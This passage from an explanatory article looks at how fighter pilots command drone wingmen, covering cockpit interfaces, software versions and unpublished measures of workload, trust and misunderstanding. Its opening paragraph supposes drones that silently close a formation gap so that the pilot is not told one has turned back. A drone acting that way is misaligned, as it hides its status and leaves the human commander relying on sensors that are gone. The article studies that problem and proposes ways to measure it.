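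A group of drones can also fail to keep its human leader informed. If one drone has to turn back and the others close the gap without telling the pilot, the formation looks intact, but the pilot may still be counting on the missing drone's sensors. A rule like Tambe's, which requires an agent to tell its team before dropping out, would prevent this only if the team included the pilot.

### A tablet in a fighter cockpit

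The F-22 has one seat, so its pilot has to command the drone while flying the fighter. How the pilot will do this is unsettled. TWZ reported in 2024 that John Clark, then head of Lockheed Martin's Skunk Works, said a tablet or other touch interface might be the fastest way to begin experiments but "may not be the end state". The alternatives included controls built into the aircraft, with no tablet.

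After the 2025 flight, Lockheed Martin (2025) said it aimed to let pilots of single-seat aircraft command drones through "simple and intuitive interfaces". The company would need to report how long pilots looked away from their own displays, how many wrong commands they sent and how their flying changed to show that the interface was simple as well as functional. The flight also tested the easiest case, with one well-prepared pilot commanding one drone.

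Pilots may find it hard to learn what a particular drone wingman will do, because the U.S. Air Force is separating the software from the aircraft. Its *Air Force validates open architecture, expands Collaborative Combat Aircraft ecosystem* reports that RTX Collins has begun semi-autonomous flight tests on the YFQ-42 and Shield AI on the YFQ-44, using a common architecture. This frees the service from dependence on one supplier and lets it adopt better software quickly, but two otherwise identical drones could respond differently to the same order. A pilot's mental model of a wingman would have to change with the software version, so the cockpit should at least show which version each drone is running.

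### What the flight programs measure

The published results mostly concern whether the equipment works. Military Times reports that a YFQ-42A carried out precise commands from a ground operator for more than four hours. Before the YFQ-44A fired a missile at a digital target in July 2026, tests in a simulated environment checked that it executed operators' commands precisely, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program*. The U.S. Air Force emphasizes in a summary that people keep oversight of weapon release.

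Precise execution is the right standard for releasing a weapon but an incomplete one for a wingman's other work, because a drone can precisely execute a command to fly to the wrong waypoint. A human wingman might ask whether the leader meant that waypoint, but a test that only compares commands with actions would count the question as a delay.

The programs do not appear to have published any of the following for flights with a fighter pilot in command:

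- The pilot's workload or trust in the drone
- How often the drone volunteered useful information, or the pilot had to ask for it
- How long misunderstandings lasted
- How well the pilot and drone recovered when something failed

Some of these results may exist but be secret, because a potential enemy would want to know how often a wingman misunderstands its leader. Without published results, outsiders cannot tell whether the problems of the synthetic pilot have gone away or whether the flights were too short and well scripted to expose them.

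In *Teammates Instead of Tools*, an experiment with links to the Air Force Research Laboratory, Rebensky and colleagues (2022) varied how much responsibility agents had for decisions in a distributed team. They assessed coordination, trust, workload and stress as well as performance. In 2021 DARPA's Air Combat Evolution program described flights in an L-29 jet trainer with sensors that recorded a pilot's physical responses. A safety pilot in the front seat followed the AI's instructions, so that it would seem to the pilot in the back that the AI was flying. As in a Wizard of Oz study, a person's role was hidden, but here the AI made the decisions and the person carried them out. Physical responses are an indirect measure of trust, however, because a racing pulse may reflect a hard turn as much as distrust.

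Larger exercises offer better opportunities than demonstrations. The U.S. Air Force reported in April 2026 that its Experimental Operations Unit had flown the YFQ-44A drone at Edwards Air Force Base to inform tactics and procedures, and that operators had taken the lead earlier than usual. The unit's commander expected some surprise when the drones reached major exercises, and Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force’s Experimental Ops Unit Flies and Maintains Anduril CCA* quotes him imagining other crews asking, "why are the robots flying with us?"

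*USAF's Fighter Drones To Make Debut In A Large Scale Exercise* (Trevithick, 2026) reported in September that Collaborative Combat Aircraft would join crewed aircraft in Emerald Flag. No account of how they performed there seems to be public. Such an exercise includes pilots who did not help develop the drones and events that the drones' programmers did not choose. Under those conditions, the synthetic pilot's scores in tests with simple programs stopped predicting its performance in flights with people.

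Evaluators could start by measuring the time between when a drone's software detects that it can't complete a task and when the pilot finds out. This needs no questionnaire in the cockpit. The drone's log would show when the software detected the problem. When the pilot found out is harder to determine, but the pilot's acknowledgment or change of plan would give a reasonable estimate. In the patrol example, a drone that reported its fuel limit immediately would leave the pilot almost half an hour to find another aircraft for the last ten minutes.
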